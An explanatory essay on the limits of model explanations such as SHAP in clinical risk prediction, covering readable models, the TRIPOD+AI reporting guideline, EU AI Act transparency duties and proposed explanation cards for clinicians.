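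*Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from the British research group CHAI, describes a model that flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading contribution. The clinician may naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the blood pressure and that treatment is urgent. That may be true, but the explanation shows only that the model used the low reading. CHAI takes a middle position, arguing that clinicians are used to subtle distinctions and can judge the value of explanations for themselves once they understand this danger. That condition matters because the comment "I can tell the patient what to change" came from a study of practising doctors.

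#### Models that are readable by design

Others would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, as Cynthia Rudin argued in the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. In Grote's summary, explanation methods can fail basic checks and so mislead, whereas a readable model needs no separate explanation. Rich Caruana's work on pneumonia supports this view, because doctors could see every curve in his additive model and correct those that looked dangerous.

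One objection to readable models is that they may predict less well. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for many medical tasks and prefers neural networks with readable parts, such as one that compares mammograms with earlier cases. This concern is stronger for images than for tables of patient records. In the studies of kidney injury and falls described earlier, plain regression models did nearly as well as more complex ones.

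A more serious objection is that a readable model also displays proxies. Doctors could see the asthma pattern in Caruana's model, but being able to read the model didn't prevent the pattern or show them how to correct it. A positive coefficient for insulin in a logistic regression can mislead a reader just as easily as a row of red dots in a SHAP summary plot. Readable models have the advantage of removing doubt about whether the plot matches the model, but they don't help readers draw conclusions about patients from the model.

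In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) accept SHAP for complex models if developers also test its stability, report it transparently and validate the model clinically. But they want readable models to remain a benchmark when performance is comparable. To test stability, they suggest repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples or with several random seeds.

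They would also fail a model whose explanation depends mainly on features without a plausible mechanism. This test is harder to justify, because it could exclude an accurate model that relies on harmless proxies. It also invites confirmation bias, since doctors can find a plausible mechanism for almost anything. Their example is a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.745, in which sedative use was among the top five features. This seems plausible because sedated patients are often on ventilators and have catheters, but the plot cannot show whether sedatives contribute to infection or only mark the sickest patients. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of colorectal cancer models, gives the better advice that a clinically plausible ranking is not biological validation, causal evidence or proof of clinical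 utility.

### What TRIPOD+AI requires

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, has 27 main items divided into 52 sub-items. None of them requires SHAP, partial dependence or any other explanation of a model's predictions.

Zhang and colleagues read the guideline differently. They write that items 12e and 14 "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation", and elsewhere summarise item 12e as "performance + interpretability". Item 12e covers the measures and plots that authors use "to evaluate model performance", such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Item 14 covers any methods they used to make the model fair, and neither item mentions explanation. Zhang and colleagues are closer to the text when they note that the guideline focuses on complete methods and risk of bias "rather than on interpretability workflows".

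The difference matters because a paper could present a SHAP plot as a requirement it has met, while leaving out something the guideline does require. Several of those requirements would help readers judge a plot:

| Item | What authors must report | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 6c | Treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them | Shows where a medicine may stand in for a disease |
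| 9b | How and when they measured each feature | Helps to reveal leakage from the diagnosis |
| 18f | Whether the analysis code is available | Can show which version of SHAP they used |
| 22 | The full model, so that others can make predictions | Lets others change the inputs and test the plot |

The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) states in Item 25 that the interpretation of results should not go beyond the findings, to prevent overinterpretation or "spin". A paper breaks this rule if it presents a prediction model's top features as causes of disease, even if its plots are correct.

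No item in the guideline specifically requires authors who publish SHAP plots to name the version of SHAP, the background data or the output scale, although each can change the plot. The guideline sets only minimum requirements, so authors can add these details and journals could require them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but it does not prescribe a method of explanation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to understand what the output means and "use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation or person using the system professionally, such as a hospital. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions for use. Where applicable, these must describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output and give deployers the information they need to interpret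 it.

Under the Act as amended in 2026, these obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems within regulated products, such as medical devices. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards. Providers that follow these standards will be legally presumed to comply.

Article 13 concerns whether users can interpret the output, so supplying a SHAP plot without guidance may not be enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that providers state which readings of an explanation are valid and which are not. This proposal, by Günther and colleagues, would move the responsibility from the doctor to the provider, who, unlike the doctor, can inspect the model.

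Their example card is for a doctor examining one heart disease prediction. It includes the envelope plots described earlier, explains in plain language how to read them, and makes clear when a dependence plot is a poor guide to changes in the prediction. Software could produce much of the text from templates.

A card for a summary plot could be shorter. For the Indonesian kidney disease model, it might read: "This model gives higher predictions to patients who use rapid-acting insulin. This does not mean that stopping insulin would lower their risk." A doctor could understand this without knowing what a SHAP value is.

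Günther and colleagues acknowledge that cards for SHAP are more technical than those for simpler explanations, and leave user studies for future work. A useful trial would give doctors the same plot with and without a card, include some wrong predictions, and ask what the doctors would tell the patient to change.
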